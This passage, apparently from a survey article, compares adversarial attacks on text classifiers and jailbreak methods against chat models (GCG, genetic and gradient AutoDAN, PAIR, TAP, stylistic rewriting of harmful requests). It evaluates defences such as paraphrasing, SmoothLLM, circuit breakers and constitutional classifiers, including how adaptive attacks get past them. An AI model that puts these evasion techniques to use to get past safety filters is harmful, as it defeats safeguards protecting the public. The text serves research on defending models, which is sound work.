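On a film-review classifier, the attack succeeded on 97% of the reviews tested and changed 14.7% of the words on average. A greedy version that used the same word changes without a population succeeded on 52%. On textual entailment, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the genetic attack succeeded 70% of the time. The sentences it could change in that task averaged nine words, which left little room for substitutions.

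Alzantot and colleagues also asked 20 volunteers to label 100 of the altered reviews, and 92.3% of the responses matched the original label.

They call their setting black-box, although the attack needs the classifier's confidence scores. Genetic AutoDAN needs similar access, so the older usage may help explain why some papers call it black-box too. Researchers still study genetic attacks on classifiers. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) uses one that also tries to replace as few words as possible.

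### Ranking words before replacing them

A genetic algorithm spends many queries on words that hardly affect the label. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, designed TextFooler to find the influential words first. The importance of a word is roughly the confidence that the classifier loses when the program deletes it:

importance of word w = p(original label | full text) − p(original label | text without w)

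TextFooler starts with the most important word and considers up to 50 near-synonyms for it. It keeps those that have the same part of speech and leave the sentence's meaning close to the original, as measured by a separate model. If any of these changes the classifier's label, TextFooler picks the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original. Otherwise it uses the one that lowers the classifier's confidence most and moves on to the next word.

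TextFooler attacked BERT, a Google language model that researchers commonly adapted for classification. On short film reviews, it reduced BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% by changing 16.7% of the words. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words, chosen at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3%, so most of the drop came from TextFooler's word ranking.

*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) kept the ranking step but used BERT to propose the replacements. BERT was trained to fill in missing words, so its suggestions depend on the whole sentence, unlike those from a fixed list of synonyms. But a word can fit the context and still change the meaning, as "dog" does when it replaces "cat" in "I like the cat". Li and colleagues therefore included the original word in BERT's input. They also had to filter out antonyms when attacking review classifiers, because BERT does not distinguish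 them from synonyms.

They compared the three attacks on a version of BERT that classified longer film reviews with 90.9% accuracy.

| Attack | Accuracy after attack | Words changed | Queries per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic | 45.7% | 4.9% | 6,493 |
| TextFooler | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| BERT-Attack | 11.4% | 4.4% | 454 |

The genetic figures come from only 50 reviews, and the attacks also had different constraints, so the table doesn't show which search is best.

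A 2022 method called Rewrite and Rollback rewrites a span of several words at a time, which avoids the broken intermediate sentences produced by changing one word at a time. It then undoes the edits the attack doesn't need, which brings the text closer to the original.

Rewordings of this kind transferred poorly between classifiers. When Jin and colleagues tried long film reviews that had fooled one model on two others, those models still labelled between 75% and 90% of them correctly, not far below their usual accuracy of about 90%. Jailbreak prompts have often transferred better, perhaps because a role-play prompt relies on abilities that most chat models share, while a synonym swap exploits a quirk of one classifier.

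### From HotFlip to GCG

Another line of attacks uses gradients to choose the replacements. HotFlip, from 2017, estimates the effect of exchanging one token for another without running the model on the new text:

change in loss ≈ (e_new − e_old) · g

Here e_old and e_new are the vectors that represent the two tokens inside the model, and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to e_old. If g is (2, −1) and e_new − e_old is (0.5, −1), the estimated change in loss is 2 × 0.5 + (−1) × (−1) = 2. One gradient computation is enough to estimate the change for every token in the vocabulary. Attacks on classifiers use replacements that raise the classifier's loss, while GCG uses ones that lower the loss on the target response.

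HotFlip still had to change a text without changing its correct label. The version in the TextAttack library limits the number of changed words and requires each replacement to have a similar meaning and the same part of speech.

In 2019, Wallace and colleagues dropped those limits with universal triggers, short strings of tokens that push a model towards a chosen output when added to almost any input. The search adds up the gradients over many inputs, so it tends to select tokens that work on most of them. The trigger leaves the original text intact, so it does not need to resemble that text, and many triggers are gibberish.

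AutoPrompt (2020) used a similar search to find prompts that draw out what a language model has learned. GCG then adapted the technique to get past refusals. Its search over 25 requests looks for a single string that works on many inputs, as a universal trigger does.

Gradient AutoDAN adds a readability requirement to this line of work, though some earlier attacks had similar requirements. Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024) note in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* that two gradient attacks on classifiers, GBDA (2021) and TextGrad (2023), optimise perplexity directly. Gradient AutoDAN differs from these in building the text from left to right.

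### The two AutoDANs in four parts

The TextAttack framework predates both AutoDANs, but most of their design fits into it.

| Part | Genetic attack on classifiers | Genetic AutoDAN | Gradient AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | A wrong label | A compliant reply | A compliant reply |
| Constraints | Near-synonyms that fit the context, with a cap on changed words | No strict rule, but edits that tend to stay readable | A readability term in the score |
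| Transformation | Replacing words | Replacing words and rewording whole prompts | Adding a token at the end |
| Search | Genetic, with word-by-word crossover | Genetic, with crossover between sentences | Gradient shortlist, then exact scores |

The framework's constraints fit AutoDAN least well. In the older attacks, the program rejects any rewording that violates a constraint. Gradient AutoDAN instead balances readability against the attack's success, so it can choose a somewhat odd token if that token helps the attack enough. The version of genetic AutoDAN that Boreiko and colleagues adapted to their bigram filter is closer to the older attacks, because it discards every candidate that exceeds a fixed limit.

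Jailbreaks also have no original label to preserve. An attack on a classifier has to keep a positive review positive to a human reader, which rules out most changes. Alzantot and colleagues, for example, allowed changes to at most 20% of a review's words. A jailbreak attacker can surround the request with as much text as the model accepts, and genetic AutoDAN adds hundreds of tokens around a short request.

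The extra freedom allows many more possible texts. With ten replaceable words and eight synonyms for each, a classifier attack has 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, versions to choose from. A 20-token suffix has about 10⁹⁰ possible versions, and a long prompt has far more.

Success is also harder to recognise when the target is a chatbot. With a classifier, the probability that guides the search also determines whether the label changes. The search against a chatbot is guided by the probability of a target response, which doesn't settle whether the attack worked, so a judge has to assess the open-ended text the chatbot returns.

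A jailbreak has to preserve the intent of the request. Both AutoDANs leave the request itself as written, but the text they add can still change how the model interprets the task. For instance, a fictional setting might lead it to write a harmless story. Neither search checks for this, so the judge has to catch it afterwards. TAP is closer to the older attacks because its evaluator discards prompts that stray from the original request before they reach the target model.

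### Separating the search from the constraints

In a second paper, *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020), Morris, Lifland and colleagues investigated why the reported success rates for TextFooler were higher than those for the genetic attack. TextFooler may have had a better search or looser constraints, so they ran both searches on BERT with the same short film reviews and the same constraints.

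| Constraints | Greedy search (TextFooler) | Genetic search | Queries, greedy | Queries, genetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's own | 91.1% | 95.0% | 77 | 3,226 |
| Stricter | 10.6% | 12.0% | 27 | 4,432 |

The genetic search did slightly better in both cases, so TextFooler's earlier lead came from its looser constraints. But the genetic search needed over 40 times as many queries under the looser constraints and over 160 times as many under the stricter ones. For most purposes, the small gain in success would not justify the extra queries.

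The same problem affects comparisons between AutoDAN and GCG. Genetic AutoDAN differs from GCG in its starting text, the changes it can make and its search method, so its better result on Llama 2 doesn't show that genetic search is better. Starting both from the same DAN prompt and allowing the same edits would compare the search methods more directly. Boreiko and colleagues' results suggest that the template matters a lot, since the most successful attack in their comparison combined a hand-written template with simple random search.

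### Whether fluency is the right constraint

Morris and colleagues also checked whether the attacks met their own constraints. They asked people to rate from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that a rewording preserved the meaning, with 4 meaning "agree". TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70. In one of TextFooler's failures, "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". A grammar checker found that 38% of the rewordings introduced errors.

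These ratings look much worse than those in the original papers, partly because the questions differed. Jin and colleagues asked whether two sentences were similar and got an average rating of 0.91 out of 1 for film reviews. Morris and colleagues object that people may call two sentences similar when they differ by only a few words, even if those words change the meaning.

Preserving the full meaning is also a stricter requirement than preserving the label. A review can lose some of its details and still be clearly negative, so the low rating for the genetic attack does not contradict the 92.3% label agreement that Alzantot and colleagues found. On other tasks, a small change in meaning can change the correct answer. *AdvExpander* (2020) reports that people labelled only 71.5% of TextFooler's examples correctly on the task of judging whether two questions meant the same thing. In one case,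 the attack replaced "mechanical" in "mechanical engineer" with "mechanised".

*AdvExpander* presents an attack that adds text instead of replacing words. People labelled the expanded examples about as accurately as the originals. Adding text leaves the original wording in place, an advantage both AutoDANs share.

Morris and colleagues then tightened TextFooler's limits until people agreed, on average, that the rewrites kept the original meaning, and they added a grammar check. The attack's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20% on all five datasets. To see which limit mattered most, they removed one at a time and measured the success rate on short film reviews.

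| Limits in force | Success rate |
|---|---|
| All | 10.6% |
| No grammar check | 11.6% |
| No limit on sentence similarity | 28.7% |
| No limit on word similarity | 52.9% |

Removing the grammar check made almost no difference, while removing either limit on meaning made the attack much easier. This shows that requiring grammatical text restricts the attack much less than requiring text with the same meaning. Grammar could still matter, because the other limits probably exclude many ungrammatical substitutes already.

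Grammar errors aren't a reliable sign of a machine attack either. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), people reworded reviews to fool a classifier, and grammar errors increased in 34.7% of their versions. Among automated attacks, the rate was 22.4% for SememePSO, 37.1% for the genetic attack and 56.5% for TextFooler.

Perplexity is a common automatic measure of the quality of reworded text. For example, *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (2019) reports it along with grammar errors and the share of words changed. Abad Rocamora and colleagues show why it is a poor guide to meaning. They scored three short sentences with GPT-2:

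| Sentence | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| This film is good | 137 |
| This film is bad | 237 |
| This film is goodd | 1,045 |

The second sentence means the opposite of the first but scores much closer to it than the misspelling does. A filter with a threshold of 500 would block the misspelling, which preserves the meaning, and let the second sentence through.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues stand to benefit from this point, because their attack, Charmer, changes individual characters and so tends to raise perplexity, but the example with "good" and "bad" still holds. Charmer changed BERT's label for every film-review sentence tested, with an average of about 1.5 character edits. Its altered sentences had an average perplexity of 569, compared with 347 for BERT-Attack's, although each average covers only that attack's successes.

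The right constraint depends on who or what will read the text. Morris and colleagues give the example of someone who downloads an illegally copied document, knows that the uploader has altered it to evade detection, and doesn't mind. The changes therefore don't need to look natural. Jailbreaking a chatbot is similar, because the person typing the prompt is the attacker and there may be no human reader to deceive. In that case, readability matters mainly for passing an automatic filter or escaping the notice of anyone reviewing the logs.

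Low perplexity serves those purposes, but it says little about whether the request has kept its intent.

### Detectors of machine-written text

Perplexity also helps identify text written by a language model, but in this case low values are suspicious. Models tend to choose likely words, so their output is often more predictable than human writing. DetectGPT, for example, makes small changes to a text and checks whether its probability falls. The probability usually falls if a model wrote the text, because the original wording was already close to the most probable version. Binoculars compares how two language models rate the same text. In *Luminol-AIDetect*, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) shuffle a text's sentences and measure the change in perplexity. They found that this change varies more for machine-written text.

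Evading such a detector is a classifier attack in the original sense, because the text looks the same to a reader and its correct label is still "machine-written", but the detector's output changes. *SilverSpeak* (Creo and Pudasaini, 2024) tested seven detectors on text with alterations that a reader can't see. The average correlation between the detectors' labels and the correct ones, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing, fell from 0.64 to 0.17 with the lightest alterations and to about zero with the heaviest.

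Many of the detectors ended up giving nearly every text the same label, which some common measures can hide. Half the texts in the test were machine-written, so a detector that labeled every text machine-written would still have an F1 score of 0.67, although its labels would provide no information.

On Vicuna, gradient AutoDAN's suffixes were far more predictable (lower in perplexity) than ordinary prompts. Zhu and colleagues considered only jailbreak filters that flag high perplexity, but a filter could also flag suspiciously low perplexity, as detectors of machine-written text do. Such a filter would probably cause many false alarms, because people often paste machine-written text into chatbots. An attacker could respond by aiming for a typical perplexity instead of the lowest possible one.

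### Safety classifiers in front of chat models

Many chat services run a safety classifier that checks a request before the model answers it. An attacker then needs a single prompt that the classifier labels harmless although a person would call it harmful, as in older attacks on classifiers, and that also gets the chat model to comply.

Changes that help with one task can hurt with the other. In Zhu and colleagues' test, for example, Microsoft's content filter stopped more of AutoDAN's readable prompts than of GCG's. Readable text around a plainly worded request may give a classifier more to recognise than gibberish does.

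Size alone does not make a language model robust to rewording. Abad Rocamora and colleagues used Llama-2-7B-Chat to classify film reviews, and the Charmer attack changed its classification of 95% of the sentences with an average of 2.6 character edits. This shows that safety training for chat gives little protection against attacks on a model's classifications. The 95% rate can't be assumed for safety classifiers, because judging film reviews is a different task from judging harmful requests.

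Training a classifier on altered examples can help, but the protection may be narrow. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained BERT film-review classifiers on two kinds of attack and tested each classifier against both kinds.

| Training | Accuracy on normal reviews | Success of character attacks | Success of word attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92% | 64% | 95% |
| With character changes | 87% | 20% | 95% |
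| With word replacements | 81% | 67% | 71% |

Each kind of training helped only against its own kind of attack. If safety classifiers behave similarly, training one on GCG's suffixes might not help it recognise AutoDAN's prompts.

### Harmful requests in an unfamiliar style

Refusal training also teaches a model, in effect, to classify requests as ones to answer or ones to decline. Rewording a harmful request until the model answers it is therefore close to a classifier attack. The rewording must preserve the request's intent, just as a classifier attack must preserve the label a human reader would give the text.

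In *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) measured how much the style of a harmful request affects whether models comply. They took requests from an existing safety benchmark, had the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 rewrite them in five literary and scholarly styles, and sent each request to 31 models as a single message. Three language models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, judged the replies by majority vote, and people reviewed uncertain cases. The original requests succeeded 3.84% of the time and the rewritten ones about 55%, ranging from 37% for the least effective style to about 65% for the most effective.

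Rewritten requests succeeded least often against Anthropic's models, at 16.7%, followed by MiniMax's at 29.2%. The success rates were around 42% for OpenAI's and Qwen's models and above 65% for those of several other providers. Even against Anthropic's models, the rewritten requests succeeded 14 percentage points more often than the originals.

Galisai and colleagues conclude that refusals depend too much on the surface form of a request. This fits Wei and colleagues' idea of mismatched generalisation, since safety training is likely to contain far more direct requests than scholarly ones. The size of the gap is good evidence that a low success rate on direct requests is a poor predictor of the rate on disguised ones.

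The evidence that style itself causes the failures is weaker, because the rewriting also changes the model's task. A model might recognise the harmful content but treat the request as an analysis task. One could separate the two effects by testing models on the same analytical tasks with the request in plain words, and on the same styles without the added task.

The result also depends on each rewritten request still being a request for the same thing. Morris and colleagues' findings are a good reason to check this with human readers. If a rewriting made a request vaguer or less harmful, a model would be right to answer it, just as a classifier is right to change its label when "good" becomes "bad". The judges lowered this risk by looking for harmful content in the reply, but they used a broad standard that included advice and workarounds as well as instructions.

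Neither of the two methods named AutoDAN would find rewritings of this kind, because both change only the text around the request. PAIR and TAP can find them, since their attacker models write the whole prompt.

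## Defences that do not depend on fluency

A perplexity filter is poorly suited to detecting attacks that read like ordinary prose. Other defences don't depend on how fluent the attack is. A developer can alter the prompt before it reaches the model, retrain the model to resist such attacks, or have a second model check the request and the reply.

### Rewording the prompt

In the simplest of these defences, a language model paraphrases each prompt and the chatbot answers the paraphrase. Liu and colleagues tested this on Vicuna-7B with 100 AdvBench requests, using GPT-3.5 as the paraphraser. GCG's success rate fell from 0.97 to 0.06, but genetic AutoDAN's fell only from 0.97 to 0.68.

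In tests of paraphrasing as a defence, the paraphraser usually dropped GCG's garbled suffix, leaving a bare request that the model is likely to refuse. An AutoDAN prompt consists of instructions, and a faithful paraphrase keeps them. The attack depends on this, because its search starts with rewordings of one prompt and would fail if rewording usually destroyed the effect.

Exact wording still matters to some extent, since paraphrasing removed about three in ten of AutoDAN's successes, presumably by undoing some of the word choices the search had made. The 0.68 may also be a little high, because Liu and colleagues counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a success, and a paraphrase that made a request vaguer would tend to produce such replies.

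In *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024) had Vicuna-13B paraphrase 100 GCG prompts. It dropped the gibberish suffix from 17 and turned it into readable instructions in the other 83, for example about the tone or format of the answer. To check whether Vicuna had invented these meanings, the researchers showed people a reply to one GCG prompt along with paraphrases of two. People matched the reply to the right paraphrase 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some suffixes therefore seem to have a meaning that the model responds to, but that meaning can't explain most of their effect, because the paraphrased prompts rarely worked as attacks.

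This defence gives ordinary users worse answers when the paraphrase loses a detail they need. Ji and colleagues tested this on a benchmark of precise requirements, such as writing a review without capital letters. Paraphrasing reduced the share of requirements met from 46.8% to 29.8% for Vicuna and from 60.8% to 40.7% for GPT-3.5. The service also has to run a language model an extra time for every prompt.

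### Scrambling the prompt and taking a vote

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, proposed a defence based on random typing errors:

1. Make N copies of the prompt and change a fixed share of the characters in each, at random.
2. Have the model answer every copy, and have a judge label each reply as a jailbreak or not.
3. If more than half the replies are jailbreaks, return one of those. Otherwise, return one of the others.

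The scheme goes with the majority, even when this means returning a reply that the judge has labelled a jailbreak. Many judges only detect whether the model refused, so they also apply that label to answers to harmless requests, and blocking every reply with the label would block those answers too.

The method exploits GCG's sensitivity to small changes in its suffixes. When Robey and colleagues replaced 10% of a suffix's characters with random ones, the attack's success rate fell below 1%. GCG tunes an exact sequence of tokens, and changing one character usually changes the tokens around it. But a language model can still understand a readable sentence with a few typos.

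Voting magnifies this difference. If an attack works on each scrambled copy with probability p, independently of the others, it survives the vote with probability

Σ C(N, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than N/2

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k copies out of N. With ten copies, a brittle attack with p = 0.2 survives only 0.6% of the time. A sturdier attack with p = 0.7 survives 85% of the time, so the vote makes it more reliable than it would be against a single scrambled copy.

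Ji, Robey and colleagues tested several defences on Vicuna-13B with attack prompts for 50 requests. They had made the prompts against the undefended model. The table shows the attacks' success rates and the share of precise requirements the model met on harmless tasks.

| Defence | GCG | PAIR | Genetic AutoDAN | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 46.8% |
| Paraphrasing | 20% | 36% | 50% | 29.8% |
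| SmoothLLM, three versions | 0–14% | 46–56% | 52–56% | 18.7–29.2% |
| Summarising, with a vote | 4% | 28% | 28% | 29.1% |
| Learned choice of rewording, with a vote | 2% | 20% | 26% | 44.2% |

SmoothLLM stopped most GCG prompts but only about half of the readable prompts. It did better on Llama-2-7B, where AutoDAN's success rate fell from 76% to between 10% and 14%. Perhaps a readable prompt that barely gets past a resistant model also depends on its exact wording.

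The last two rows are versions of Ji and colleagues' own defence, which changes prompts in ways meant to preserve their meaning instead of adding typing errors. Summarising works fairly well against AutoDAN, probably because a summary can leave out the fictional setting, but it also leaves out things that ordinary users want. In the last row, a small network chooses among seven kinds of rewording for each prompt. It tends to summarise or reformat attacks and only correct the spelling of harmless prompts.

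The researchers trained this network partly on prompts from the benchmark in the last column, which could make the defence's effect on performance look too small. However, the drop was similarly small on AlpacaEval, which they hadn't used for training. There, GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to a reference model's 84.4% of the time with the defence and 86.9% without it.

All the voting schemes multiply the computation, because the model has to answer N prompts instead of one. Robey and colleagues suggest that even two copies help. They also describe a variant, meant to avoid the loss of quality on harmless prompts, that returns the model's answer to the original, unscrambled prompt if the vote finds no jailbreak. They report that this kept the model's full performance and a similar level of protection. As published, though, the rule would return the harmful answer whenever scrambling had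 stopped an attack, so the description probably contains a mistake.

### Training the model to resist

In adversarial training, developers train the model to refuse attack prompts. Liu and colleagues tried a simple version on Vicuna-7B. It reduced GCG's successes only from 97 to 94 out of 100 requests, and genetic AutoDAN's from 97 to 93.

Training on newly generated attacks should work better, but each GCG suffix takes hundreds of thousands of model evaluations. HarmBench (2024) introduced R2D2, a method that reduces this computation by keeping a pool of GCG attacks throughout training. R2D2 repeatedly improves some of these attacks for a few steps against the current model, then trains the model to refuse them and to make their target responses less likely.

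Representation rerouting, the training method behind circuit breakers, changes the model's internal activity rather than training it to refuse. Developers train a copy of the model until its activity on harmful text no longer resembles the original's, while keeping its activity on harmless text close to the original's. If the copy starts to write a harmful answer, it tends to produce nonsense. In principle, this works however the attacker words the prompt.

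Mura and colleagues tested models with both kinds of training in their October 2025 comparison. The table shows attack success rates on 159 requests, before any perplexity filter was applied.

| Attack | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B, rerouted | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B, rerouted | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic AutoDAN | 94.3% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 8.8% |
| GCG | 79.9% | 0.6% | 1.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
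| Template with random search | 88.1% | 1.6% | 91.2% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| LatentBreak | 75.5% | 23.9% | 28.3% | 5.7% | 22.0% |

AutoDAN's 0% success rate on the rerouted Llama-3 is not very informative, because the attack hardly worked on the standard version either. The Mistral result is much more informative, as is the template attack's fall from 91.2% to zero on Llama-3. LatentBreak, which uses the model's internal activity to choose replacement words, was the only attack in the table to keep a substantial success rate on the rerouted Mistral.

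R2D2 also seems to have protected against more than the attack it was trained on. In HarmBench's test, genetic AutoDAN succeeded 97.5% of the time against Zephyr-7B, the model R2D2 was built from, and 8.8% of the time against R2D2. But PAIR succeeded against R2D2 on 57.2% of requests and TAP on 78.6%, similar to their rates on Vicuna-13B, which has no such protection.

The target response may explain why AutoDAN failed against R2D2 while the other two readable attacks, PAIR and TAP, worked. AutoDAN and GCG both try to raise the probability of the target response, which R2D2's training pushes down. PAIR and TAP may ask the model to begin with a compliant opening, but they don't optimise the probability of that opening. They choose which prompts to build on by how a judge scores the whole reply. If this is right, AutoDAN's 8.8% success rate is a poor guide to how R2D2 handles readable prompts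 in general.

Neither kind of training adds computation when the model answers a user. However, the model may refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as dark role-play in fiction, or respond to them incoherently.

### Checking requests and replies

A separate classifier can block a harmful exchange even after the chatbot has complied. If an attacker uses a fictional setting to get a harmful answer, the classifier still checks the answer's content.

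*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic trains such classifiers. The developers first write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, for example, it permits explaining school chemistry and forbids helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training then writes example requests and answers for each category. The developers vary these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks. They also have a model invent new attacks, and they add a large pool of harmless text to reduce false alarms.

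One classifier screens the request. Another screens the reply as the chatbot generates it. After each token, it estimates how likely the complete reply is to be harmful, and if the estimate crosses a threshold, the system stops the reply.

Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours. They submitted 113 reports, but none described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. Participants tried role-play and templates such as DAN, which were the attempts most similar to AutoDAN's prompts. In the best reports, they mostly rephrased the questions to sound harmless or drew out very long answers that scored well under the grading scheme.

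However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would make a chatbot close to useless. The much lower figures that people usually quote come from a later version, trained to block chemical-weapons content. It refused an extra 0.38% of a sample of 5,000 real conversations and needed 23.7% more compute to run the model. In automated tests with unfamiliar jailbreaks, it reduced the success rate from 86% to under 5%, but the paid participants never attacked it, as their 4,720 hours were spent on the prototype. The later version also refused harmless chemistry questions more often than other questions.

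The successor, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, developed for Claude Sonnet 4.5, judges each reply together with the request. This makes it harder to disguise an answer so that it looks harmless by itself. It works in two stages:

1. A probe reads the chatbot's internal activations as it writes. The chatbot has already computed these numbers, and the probe only takes a weighted sum of them, so it costs almost nothing to run.
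2. If the probe's score is high enough, a larger classifier reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to block it. This happened for about 5.5% of traffic.

Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because it only passes exchanges on to the next stage. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the whole system flagged 0.05% of requests. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but their own version of the older system flagged only 0.073%, so the improvement in refusals is smaller than it first appears. The saving in computation is much clearer, since the new system's overhead is 3.5% of the old one's. If the old overhead was still around 23.7%, the new one adds less than 1% to the computation needed to run the chatbot.

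In about 1,736 hours of paid attacks on the new system, participants found one serious weakness in roughly 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 attempts on the older system. At the older rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The new system is probably sturdier, but one case is too few to show by how much.

These tests covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Many of the AdvBench requests used to test AutoDAN concern other subjects, such as cybercrime and misinformation, and a classifier trained only on weapons would not have learned to block them.

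Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that whether someone can misuse a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on what safeguards its developers build and how they test them. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, lists pausing model launches among the company's voluntary safety steps. The good results from January concerned an earlier model and a few kinds of weapon, so they may not apply to newer models. Even if a filter keeps letting through the same share of attacks, those attacks become more dangerous as the model behind it becomes more capable.

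### Attackers who adapt

Most of these results come from fixed attacks, which the researchers made without taking the defence into account. A real attacker can try a prompt against the defended system and change the prompt if it fails. Ji and colleagues measured the difference by running genetic AutoDAN directly against each defended version of Vicuna-13B.

| Defence | Fixed AutoDAN prompts | Adaptive AutoDAN |
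|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 90% |
| Deleting parts of the prompt and checking the rest | 2% | 60% |
| Learned choice of rewording, with a vote | 26% | 42% |
| Summarising, with a vote | 28% | 46% |
| Having a language model check the reply | 30% | 70% |
| Paraphrasing | 50% | 60% |
| SmoothLLM, inserting characters | 52% | 78% |
| SmoothLLM, replacing characters | 56% | 56% |

The defence that stopped almost all fixed prompts failed on 60% of requests once the attack could adapt. It was also among the defences that most reduced the model's usefulness, halving the share of precise requirements that Vicuna met. The two tests evidently used different attack runs, since even the undefended rates differ. But although the adaptive attack had a lower success rate than the fixed prompts against the undefended model, its success rate was at least as high against every defence in the table.

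Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found the same problem across a wider range of defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025). They tuned attacks to each of 12 published defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the 12.

An adaptive test can also be too weak, as Boreiko and colleagues argued about the first tests of perplexity filters. Robey and colleagues adapted GCG to SmoothLLM and found the adapted attack no stronger than the original, but the adaptive AutoDAN succeeded on more than half of requests against the same defence. Likewise, AutoDAN's 0% success rate on the rerouted models shows only that they stopped AutoDAN as published.

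The paid tests of Anthropic's classifiers are harder to pass, because people can change their whole approach after a failure. Sharma and colleagues told participants how the system was built and, for most of the programme, which of their answers had passed, which is more than a real attacker would learn. But the result depends on who takes part. Participants in the paid programme found no universal jailbreak for an intermediate version of the 2026 system, but experts outside the programme found one, with substantial effort and automated tools.
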